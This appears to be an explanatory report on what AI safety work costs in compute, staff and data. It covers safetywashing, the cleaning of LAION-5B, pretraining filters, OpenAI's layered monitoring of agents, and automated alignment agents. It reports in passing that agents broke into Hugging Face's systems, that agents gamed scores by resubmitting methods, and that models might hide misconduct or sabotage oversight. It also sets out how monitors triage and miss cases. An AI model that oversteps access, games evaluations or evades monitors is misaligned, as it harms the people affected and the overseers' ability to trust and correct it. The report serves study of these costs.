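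### Safety scores that rise with capability

Safety and capability can also rise together, which makes it hard to tell which one a company has paid for. Richard Ren and colleagues studied this problem in *Safetywashing*. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then gave each model a capability score, a sum of its 12 results weighted to make the models' scores differ as much as possible. This score, called the first principal component, captured about 71 percent of the variation among the models. Llama-3 70B, a fairly large model, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

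Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and −100 percent means it is reversed. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety test that correlates that strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from a capability test. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40 percent low.

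| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on overseeing AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
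| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | It withstands tricks that people use to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the tests that Ren and colleagues studied rise with capability. A company can improve those scores just by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Stronger models do not reliably do better on tests of bias and jailbreaks, so progress there needs separate work. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge get worse as models improve, so the need for that work grows.

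InstructGPT's clearest successes were in human preference and truthfulness, which a larger model would also have improved. It did not improve on CrowS-Pairs, where model size helps little. But Ouyang and colleagues compared models of the same size with and without human feedback, so size can't explain the improvement. InstructGPT is better evidence of spillover from safety work than any correlation in the table, because the researchers changed the training and observed the result. We can't tell from a correlation across models whether safety research made any of them more capable.

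Huang and colleagues used GPQA, whose scores have a 77.7 percent correlation with capability, to measure reasoning. Other researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The same fall in a model's GPQA score could therefore count as a safety tax in one study and a safety failure in another.

One objection to *Safetywashing* is that researchers can avoid the problem by testing safety methods on a fixed model, as OpenAI did. Ren and colleagues reply that such customs don't last. For example, early research on whether image classifiers work on corrupted pictures used scores that corrected for general accuracy, but later work gradually returned to uncorrected scores.

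Defenders of alignment research can also object that it aims to do more than please users. A model might keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but pursue the wrong goal, and more skill would not fix that. Ren and colleagues answer that if this danger is real, current alignment tests fail to capture it. That is a strong criticism of the tests, but it does little to discredit the research, since a problem can be serious before anyone can measure it well. It does make it risky to reserve money or chips for anything labeled "safety", because some of those resources may go to ordinary capability work.

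### AI raters and longer training

InstructGPT is a poor guide to what such training costs now, because developers have changed both the raters and the reinforcement learning.

AI models now do much of the rating. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a model uses a list of written principles to compare two answers, and its choices replace those of human raters on questions of harm. MT-Bench also uses language models as graders. Each judgement takes a run of a large model instead of a few minutes of a person's time. Ethics work that once needed more raters therefore now needs more chips, and so does using models to oversee deployed AI systems.

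Companies still buy a lot of human work, though not always as cheaply as in Kenya. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data to customers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024. Such data serves both capability and ethics, so the two now compete for a large budget, as they already competed for raters' time in InstructGPT.

Reinforcement learning has grown too. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, used it on a large scale to teach the model to reason, with fixed rules deciding whether an answer earned a reward. Where rules can check the answer, training can continue without more human rankings for as long as the developer has chips and suitable problems. Each attempt is also longer. OpenAI limited InstructGPT's answers to about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), whereas a reasoning model may write many times that on a hard problem.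 If each of InstructGPT's 256,000 attempts had run to 10,000 tokens, the model would have written at least ten times as much text during training.

After teaching R1 to reason, DeepSeek ran a second stage of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and harmless and to refine its reasoning. Safety and capability thus shared a training run, and any chip that DeepSeek used on harmlessness could have been used to train the model further on mathematics. *SAVeR²* also uses reinforcement learning for safety. Such a method will probably take far more compute than DirectRefusal, which took Huang and colleagues ten minutes, so a developer that wants to avoid the loss in performance may have to use more compute.

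## LAION-5B and the cost of clean training data

On the "different inputs" view, the quantity and quality of data are separate resources. LAION-5B, a free collection of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, is a good test of this view because outsiders could inspect it. After a researcher found links to pictures of child sexual abuse, LAION removed every such link known to child protection groups and lost very little useful data. But the cleaning took eight months and depended on outside experts, and by then developers had trained popular image generators on the original. The LAION case concerns the care of datasets, whereas experiments that remove dangerous knowledge from training data belong to safety research.

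### How LAION collected the pictures

LAION, a small non-profit, wanted university researchers to be able to study the kind of models that large companies were building. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on 400 million captioned pictures, and released the model but not the pictures. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built a public substitute. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and looked for pictures with alt-text, a short description that screen readers can read aloud to blind users. About 300 cheap rented computers downloaded the pictures, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.

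Alt-text is often advertising or a string of keywords, so the team used CLIP itself to discard captions that did not fit. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and a picture and a caption with similar meanings get similar lists. The team compared the lists with a standard formula:

similarity = (p · c) / (|p| × |c|)

Here p is the picture's list and c is the caption's. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26, which removed about 90 percent of the roughly 50 billion candidates.

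All this cost very little. According to Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database*, the team worked without pay and received a single donation from the machine learning company Hugging Face in 2021. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, then offered to cover the computing costs, and the team got access to chips that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Mostaque wanted the data for his own product. His company, Stability AI, used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and hired two of LAION's researchers.

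The CLIP filter was a severe quality filter, but it measured only whether a caption matched its picture, so an accurately captioned picture of abuse would pass. Dean and Larsen count data filtering as capability work, which fits this filter well because its purpose was to make the data more useful for training.

The team filtered less strictly for ethical quality. It tried to remove illegal pictures using CLIP's embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP uses to represent images. It also used a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to score every picture for sexual content, but it kept the flagged pictures, about 3 percent of the total, and let users decide whether to drop them. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to encourage research on curating datasets, which needs bad examples as well as good ones. They advised against using the dataset outside academic research.

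Beaumont (2022) reports in the announcement *LAION-5B* that the classifier was right on 96 percent of 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. That is a good score, but even a low error rate produces many mistakes in a very large dataset. If 175 million pictures were unsuitable and the classifier missed one in 25 of them, it would have missed 7 million.

### Hateful captions in a larger collection

LAION had already published a smaller collection, LAION-400M, with about 400 million pairs. The English part of LAION-5B has 2.3 billion. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared the two to find out whether a larger collection contains a larger share of hateful text. They took 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two collections, and a free program gave each caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it targeted particular people, and that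 it was aggressive. From these they calculated a hate content rate:

hate content rate = 100 × (captions with any of the three scores above 0.5) / (captions checked)

An earlier version of the audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), gives a rate of 0.298 percent for the smaller collection and 0.344 percent for the larger, a relative rise of about 15 percent. The later version puts the rise at nearly 12 percent. The share of such captions grew modestly, but if the samples are typical, their number grew from about 1.2 million to about 7.9 million.

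Something other than size may have caused the higher rate. LAION had also lowered the similarity threshold for English pairs from 0.30 to 0.28, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that the larger collection drew more heavily on poor parts of the archive. Either explanation would still link quantity to quality, because lowering the threshold and using worse websites both get more data out of the same archive and would both reduce quality somewhat. The measurement is also rough, because the program scores hostile political text as hate speech. It gave a headline complaining about government spending on illegal immigrants a hatefulness score of 0.902.

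The auditors checked about 0.6 percent of the larger collection's captions because they lacked the compute to check more. The shortage limited even dataset care, the kind of ethics work that seems to depend most on people and least on compute.

Birhane and colleagues also criticise the belief, which they find throughout the field, that scale can replace care. They quote a paper on ALIGN, a Google image model, that presents larger datasets as a way to avoid "heavy work on data curation and annotation". A developer who believes this will collect more data to save on the staff needed to curate it.

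### The search for abuse images

Researchers can legally read captions, but in most countries they may not seek out child abuse images, let alone store them. David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, found a way to check the dataset for such images without viewing them. He began in September 2023, after an outsider had reported suspicious pictures there but could not get anyone to act. He describes the work in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

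Thiel relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a picture's fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. By default, the service accepted about five pictures a second. Checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years at that rate, so he had to guess where to look, starting with the pictures that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be sexual. When PhotoDNA found a match, he sent the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to look at such material, for them to confirm or reject. He then used the lists of numbers representing the confirmed pictures to find similar ones and scanned those too. Thorn, a child safety organisation, supplied a classifier for previously unrecorded abuse images, and a US centre for missing and exploited children supplied more fingerprints.

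Thiel published the results in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He had found 3,226 suspected child sexual abuse images, and outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*). About 30 percent of the links he checked were already dead, so developers who downloaded the pictures earlier may have trained on more abuse images than he found.

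Such a small number of pictures may have had little effect on the models. The report makes only cautious claims about their effect, because an image generator that has learned about children and about sexual activity separately can combine the two. It describes some influence as likely and identifies repeated copies as a concern, because they could strengthen a model's ability to depict particular victims.

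LAION could have prevented most of this at little cost. Thiel told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation, it could have filtered out every known abuse image while collecting the data. Instead, it relied partly on keywords, including "underaged", which people who share such pictures are unlikely to use. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that his impression was that AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures had built the dataset. LAION's leaders did know of the danger, which they discussed in public chats from 2021 that 404 Media found. The "different inputs" view is right on this point, because LAION lacked expertise and access to lists of image fingerprints, and more chips would have provided neither.

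The audit was possible only because LAION had published its links. Thiel suspects that other companies' image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but those companies keep their training data secret. LAION may therefore look worse than developers who were no more careful.

### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before the report came out, even though Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

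The cleaning consisted mostly of comparing fingerprints. The Canadian centre provided 14 million and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, 2.2 million, and Thiel added some more. LAION had already computed fingerprints of its own pictures in early 2023 to stop attackers from slipping altered pictures into the dataset, so work on security made the later work on child safety easier. The comparison found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION thinks most of the others were dead. Nobody at LAION had to open any of the links, whereas the Kenyan workers who labelled texts for OpenAI had to read descriptions of such abuse.

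Publishing the cleaned dataset was harder than cleaning it, because many people had copies of the original and could have compared the two versions to get a list of links to child abuse. To prevent this, LAION also removed a much larger number of harmless links. The lighter of its two new versions drops pictures that score above 0.95 on the classifier if their captions also contain suspicious keywords. That removed 65 million pairs, or 1.1 percent, which is about 29,000 for every matching link. The stricter version drops most sexual content, which removed 176 million pairs, or 3 percent. These figures may understate the loss, because LAION gives the size of the new dataset as 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original.

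The new version didn't change the models that developers had already trained. Thiel estimated that probably thousands were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, and he wanted platforms to stop distributing those without safety measures. A developer who removes a picture before training saves a little compute, but removing its influence afterwards may require training the model again.

### Why developers neglect data

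Professionals also neglect data, without the excuse that LAION's volunteers had. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people building AI for purposes such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West Africa. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each.

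The researchers were looking for data cascades, their term for early data problems that cause a series of worse problems later. In one case, an Indian team predicted where poachers would strike next, but patrols who received the predictions said they were wrong. Most of the poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Following the predictions could have drawn patrols away from the places that needed them. Of those interviewed, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more.

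| Source of the cascade | Share of those interviewed |
|---|---|
| The physical world differs from the training data, for instance because wind moves a camera | 54.7% |
| Developers make decisions that need a doctor, ranger or other specialist | 43.4% |
| The people who collect the data have little reason to do it well | 32.1% |
| Nobody wrote down how the data came about | 20.8% |

People told the interviewers that work on models brings prestige, publications and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and so earn little reward. The paper's title quotes a developer in Indian healthcare. University courses mostly use small, tidy datasets, so graduates often don't know how to collect or clean their own. Clients expect impressive accuracy but are reluctant to pay for good data, and deadlines often leave no time to improve it.

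Here, model work competes with data work mainly for people's time, especially that of ambitious people, and hardly at all for chips. A delay can relieve some of the pressure, and Anthropic cleaned training data during its delay in 2026. The 53 interviews can't show how common cascades are in AI development generally. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts, relied on self-reports, and chose fields where good data is unusually scarce. Their explanation of why people prefer model work is probably more reliable than their percentages.

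Neglecting data work also hurts capability. One team trained a model to detect eye disease using perfectly clean images, and it failed on real images with specks of dust. More care with the data would have made the model both more accurate and safer for patients, so managers who cut data work to finish a model sooner can lose both accuracy and safety.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

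Developers can also filter training data to keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon. Refusal training, such as Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal, leaves the knowledge in the model's parameters. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* points out that refusals are a plausible defence only when people have to use a model through an interface its developer monitors.

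In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit group that builds open models), the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, so that an attacker who removed a model's refusals would get little dangerous information from it. O'Brien, one of the researchers, calls the result encouraging in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. He writes that simple filtering seems to be an effective way to prevent unsafe knowledge, although it has limitations and leaves open questions. One limitation is that a model that never learned a dangerous recipe can still use one it finds with a search tool.

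Anthropic ran a similar experiment, in which Jan Leike took part after moving there from OpenAI. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed it from the data, and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to random guessing, while the models kept their beneficial abilities. For example, if guessing scored 25 percent and the unfiltered model scored 55 percent, the filtered model would lose about a third of that 30-point advantage and score about 45 percent. This is a real reduction, but such a model would still contain a good deal of information about weapons.

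A filter that discards whole documents will either let some dangerous passages through or throw out useful text along with them. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, describes a method that removes individual tokens instead. The researchers tested it on medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens preserved more of everything else than removing documents did. With filtering, a model of 1.8 billion parameters would need about 7,000 times as much compute to reach the same level of medical knowledge. The result may not carry over to the largest current models, since GPT-3 already had almost a hundred times as many parameters in 2020.

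### What a filter costs

Running a filter takes much less compute than training a model. In one experiment, LAION trained a fairly large CLIP model on 34 billion pictures, counting repeats. Training on a picture takes roughly three times as much compute as scoring it, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the model. Using the same model to check all 2.3 billion pictures with English captions once would therefore take about 2 percent of the compute used to train it. LAION's smaller CLIP model is almost six times as fast and would need about 0.4 percent. LAION's classifier needed even less compute because it used lists of numbers that LAION had already computed for other purposes.

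Finding out whether a filter works is much more expensive. Researchers have to pretrain one model on the filtered data and another on the original, then repeat this at several sizes to learn whether the effect holds for larger models. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI says that such public research is rare because most universities and non-profit groups don't have the time and money. EleutherAI and another group wanted to study how filtering works at different scales but did not have enough compute.

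Biderman adds that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do have the resources but reveal little about their training data. OpenAI has said that it reused an existing filter to remove hazardous biological knowledge from the training data for its 2025 open-weight model. Developers compete for chips, but any number of them can use the same filter, so if companies shared their filters, other developers could avoid much of the expense.

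How much filtering harms a model depends on what the filter removes. LAION trained the same model for the same time on the 400 million pairs and on the 2.3 billion. The larger set raised its accuracy on a standard image recognition test from 73.9 to 75.4 percent. If every doubling of the data helps equally, a developer who discards a random 3 percent will lose about 0.03 percentage points of accuracy, too little to notice.

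Real filters do not remove data at random, though. Birhane and colleagues cite research in which programs trained to detect abuse were much more likely to flag tweets in African-American English. A developer who cleaned a dataset with such a program would lose little text overall but much of what some Black Americans write, and the model might then serve them worse. Removing all abusive text could also make a model worse at recognising abuse, a serious drawback if the developer wants to use it for moderation. The same problem arises in biology, because much of what helps someone make a pathogen also helps someone make a vaccine. In these cases the developer has to give up some useful data for safety, even if it has plenty of computing power.

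Other filters improve both safety and capability. Birhane and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 30 percent of the pairs in the English part of LAION-5B are duplicates. Repeated pictures use up training time and teach the model little that is new. They also make it more likely to memorise a picture and reproduce it exactly, which harms the privacy of anyone in it. Removing them shrinks the dataset and probably improves the model. Schuhmann and colleagues expected that filtering with a larger CLIP model would give cleaner data, but no larger version was available when they began. A developer with such a model can now get better data by using more compute.

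## The compute cost of monitoring AI with AI

A developer can filter a dataset once, before training, but has to monitor a model for as long as it runs. People used to do most of that monitoring, but AI models now do much of it, using the kind of chips that capability research also needs. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its most capable models took about 20 percent as much compute as running them. AI agents that do safety research also need chips. The evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic and mostly concerns safety research, although the agents also worked on social bias and privacy.

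### From human reviewers to monitoring models

Setting up an AI monitor still took OpenAI considerable human labour in April 2025. Testers spent about 1,000 hours marking unsafe conversations about biological risks with two new models, o3 and o4-mini, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch's. A separate model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, ran alongside o3 and o4-mini and instructed them to refuse dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI also kept some human monitoring because its tests had not covered users who keep trying after a refusal. The testers' work was a one-time expense, but the monitor uses compute whenever someone uses the models.

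Agents are harder for people to review because they can work for hours and leave long records of commands and reasoning. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company extended its automated monitoring. The monitoring had previously concentrated on OpenAI staff's use of the newest models and on the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). After the change, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, for instance to run code. For Astra, a then unreleased model that OpenAI thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

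Small detectors called activation classifiers check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. When they find a worrying pattern, they pass the case to AI investigators, which use more compute. The investigators review the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

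People decide how to respond to alerts. For the most serious ones, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) sets out a version with four layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes. Detectors that use little compute come first. OpenAI passes on the activity they flag, plus a random 5 percent of the rest in case they missed something. A model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case and can run its own code. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the agent's records with network logs and other outside evidence. The most advanced reinforcement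 learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the detectors and go straight to the reviewing model.

These stages reduce the number of cases that reach a person, but apparently not by enough. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from alerting staff around the clock about every kind of work. Only alerts about the most advanced training can go out at night. Other alerts go out during working hours, except those for internal Codex traffic, which OpenAI has turned off.

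Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents complete a million tasks a day and the monitoring system raises a false alarm on one in 10,000. If each of the 100 false alarms took half an hour to clear, staff would spend 50 hours a day on them. A second automated check that filtered out nine in ten would save 45 of those hours but use more compute. Human attention would still be scarce, consistent with the "different inputs" view, but a company can save some of it by using more chips.

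Stopping a job should need very little compute by comparison. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI announced in November. Before a model produces output for a research job, the software checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. A monitoring system can cause that permission to be withdrawn, which stops the model within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all research jobs lose permission.

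### What the 20 percent measures

OpenAI put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and added that it varied substantially between kinds of work. The percentage therefore refers only to the compute that runs the monitored models. It does not refer to unmonitored inference, to pretraining, or to the part of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's parameters. To get the cost as a share of everything a company uses, one has to multiply:

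monitoring as a share of all compute = overhead × monitored share of all compute

If 30 percent of a company's compute is monitored inference, monitoring costs 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percent of the total. (It is a coincidence that Anthropic reported 6 percent for safety's share of its research compute.)

| Share of compute that the company monitors | Cost at 20% overhead | Cost at 2% overhead |
|---|---|---|
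| 10% | 2% of all compute | 0.2% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 12% | 1.2% |

OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, so nobody outside the company can tell which row is closest to its real situation. Coverage has also grown since the August estimate. By late October it included all internal Codex traffic and most work with models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

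Some news reports made the figure sound much larger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the cost as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". Monitoring would take only a sixth of a cluster even if the cluster did nothing but monitored inference, because every 100 chips running models would need 20 more for monitoring. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* says AI companies devote 20 percent of their resources to alignment problems, though the article explains that OpenAI did not mean 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers. The mistake is easier to make because OpenAI's 2023 promise happened to use the same number.

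Monitoring takes compute from the work being monitored. If a company has 30 units of compute for that work and can't get more, using 5 for monitoring leaves 25 to run the models, so it gets a sixth less done. When capability research doubles, the compute needed to monitor it doubles too, unless the company monitors a smaller share of the work or finds a method that needs less compute. A safety team's budget, by contrast, can stay the same. Safety researchers need compute for monitoring too, because they have to monitor their tests of powerful models that can use tools, even when a test's whole purpose is to find dangerous behaviour.

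Monitoring need not delay training much, because OpenAI lets the run continue while investigators work. The company also leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags something, since a model that lost reward for visible misconduct might learn to hide it. The extra compute therefore does not directly improve the monitored model. An early alert can prevent an expensive accident, but it can also lead managers to stop training, as an alert did in September. The benefit to alignment research is clearer, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks flags through a training run to find out when bad behaviour emerges and how training contributes to it.

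OpenAI pays for the monitoring, at least at first. A spokesperson told The Register that the cost came from internal research and that customers would not be billed, The Next Web reports. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so its investors probably bear much of the expense. The monitoring may also leave less compute for other projects, because Altman said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. Customers could also get slower answers if the chips would otherwise have served them.

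### How quickly the cost can fall

Anthropic has already greatly reduced the compute needed for a narrower kind of monitoring. Its Constitutional Classifiers check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They run on customers' traffic, so the compute they use grows with sales, whereas the compute used by OpenAI's August system grows with research. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

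A year later Anthropic published a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. It refused 0.05 percent of ordinary requests and used a fortieth of the compute of a simpler classifier Anthropic had built for comparison. The saving is clearly large, but the new overhead can't be calculated by dividing 23.7 by 40, because the simpler classifier was not the 2025 system.

Most of the compute savings come from scrutinizing some conversations more than others. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes a design in which a detector that needs little compute checks every conversation, and a large model checks only those the detector finds suspicious. Google DeepMind reached the same design in its own work. Suppose the detector uses 0.5 percent as much compute as the conversation it monitors, and the large model uses 25 percent. If 2 percent of conversations need the large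 model, monitoring adds an average of 0.5 + 0.02 × 25, or 1 percent, to the compute used.

OpenAI's August system already worked in stages and still had a compute cost of about 20 percent, so it can't get the same saving by adopting stages. Its task is also harder because it looks for a model that misbehaves on its own, possibly in a way nobody has seen before, while the classifiers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind deal with people who misuse a model.

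Checks that use less compute can make more mistakes. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, which are much harder. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes for the same level of protection, so chemists with legitimate questions benefit when the developer uses more compute. Diario TI reports that at OpenAI, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. Capability research can therefore improve oversight by producing models that make better monitors, but a company that runs its best model as a monitor can't use those chips for other work at the same time.

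### AI agents as safety researchers

In Anthropic's April 2026 project, nine agents outperformed two human researchers on a single problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8 model.

The agents tried to correct ten faults in small open models: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to instructions hidden in a document, power seeking, deception, claims that a source does not support, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success) and false confidence.

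For each fault, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five chose a method, described it in a short paper and submitted its code to a monitoring model, which rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one H200 chip to train the faulty model. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to see, and the agents repeated the process.

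The score on each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rose from 40 to 70 percent would have closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests, which is zero if a method achieves nothing on any one of them. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, academic questions or following instructions, so an agent could not succeed by accepting a large alignment tax like DirectRefusal's.

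For each of the ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

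The comparison favored the agents, because they saw a score after every attempt and could try again, while the people submitted an idea once and never learned how it had done. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods for each fault, and because the scores were noisy, the top one is likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas. Their other experiment is more informative about whether agents need human guidance. They started 30 runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and both sets of runs did about equally well.

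An hour of an agent's work cost about $4 in inference, compared with $150 for an hour of a researcher's work. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. These costs exclude the chips used for training. At half an hour each, 150 methods take 75 hours on one H200, a trivial amount for a leading company.

The researchers also tried a model much closer to a commercial product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways to train it. The best resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The method needed only about 2,400 training examples, whereas Meta had used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat model.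 But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

### Safety research as a buyer of compute

Results like these support an argument that safety teams will buy large amounts of compute once their research is automated. Human researchers can use only as many chips as they can plan experiments for, and agents remove much of that limit. For the price of one hour of a researcher's time, Chen and colleagues could run an agent for about 37 hours, and every method it proposes needs a training run and a set of tests.

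Chen and colleagues' experiments used little compute because the faults they studied show up quickly in small models. Trying 1,601 methods took about 800 chip-hours of training. They expect that some harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each method had needed five days on eight chips, the total would have been about 1.5 million chip-hours. The agents also need monitoring. Chen and colleagues used other AI models to look for cheating and found it in 2.4 percent of the attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score.

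The argument is weakest where nobody can score the result automatically. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. An automated programme could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and a company would wrongly believe its next model was safe. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone. More chips would produce more of this work but would not make it easier to check, so careful human judgement would remain the limit.

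According to one forecast, AI will make most kinds of capability research ten times faster before it does so for safety research. One reason is that capability gains are easier to measure. A researcher trying to make training cheaper can measure the saving, and an agent can learn from thousands of such measurements, but it is much harder to test whether a theory of alignment is right. Companies also expect to earn more from automating capability research, and a model with goals of its own would have more reason to sabotage the research meant to control it.

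The forecast is uncertain, partly because chips limit the two kinds of research differently. Testing a new pretraining method may require training a large model, so extra agents would not help much without extra chips. Theoretical alignment work needs few experiments and could gain more from agents, if someone could check the results. Capability researchers may also lose some of their advantage in measurement as models improve, since a model that can work by itself for a week takes a week to test. Chen and colleagues nevertheless worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If they are right, automation will increase the capability progress a company gets from each chip before it increases the safety progress, and managers will give up more capability progress for each chip they assign to a safety team.

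## Microsoft's ethics team and the number of safety staff in AI companies

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team advised product designers, which took people and time but hardly any chips. The "different inputs" view therefore implies that the company's work on more capable products posed little threat to the team. The team peaked at about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, while hurrying to sell products built on OpenAI's models. The scarcest resource was probably time before a launch.

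The number of people doing such work across the industry is hard to establish. The best-known estimate, from March 2026, is 373 at four leading companies, and three of the four say it is too low. These headcounts mostly cover safety work rather than the fairness and product design work involved in the Microsoft case.

### The end of Ethics and Society

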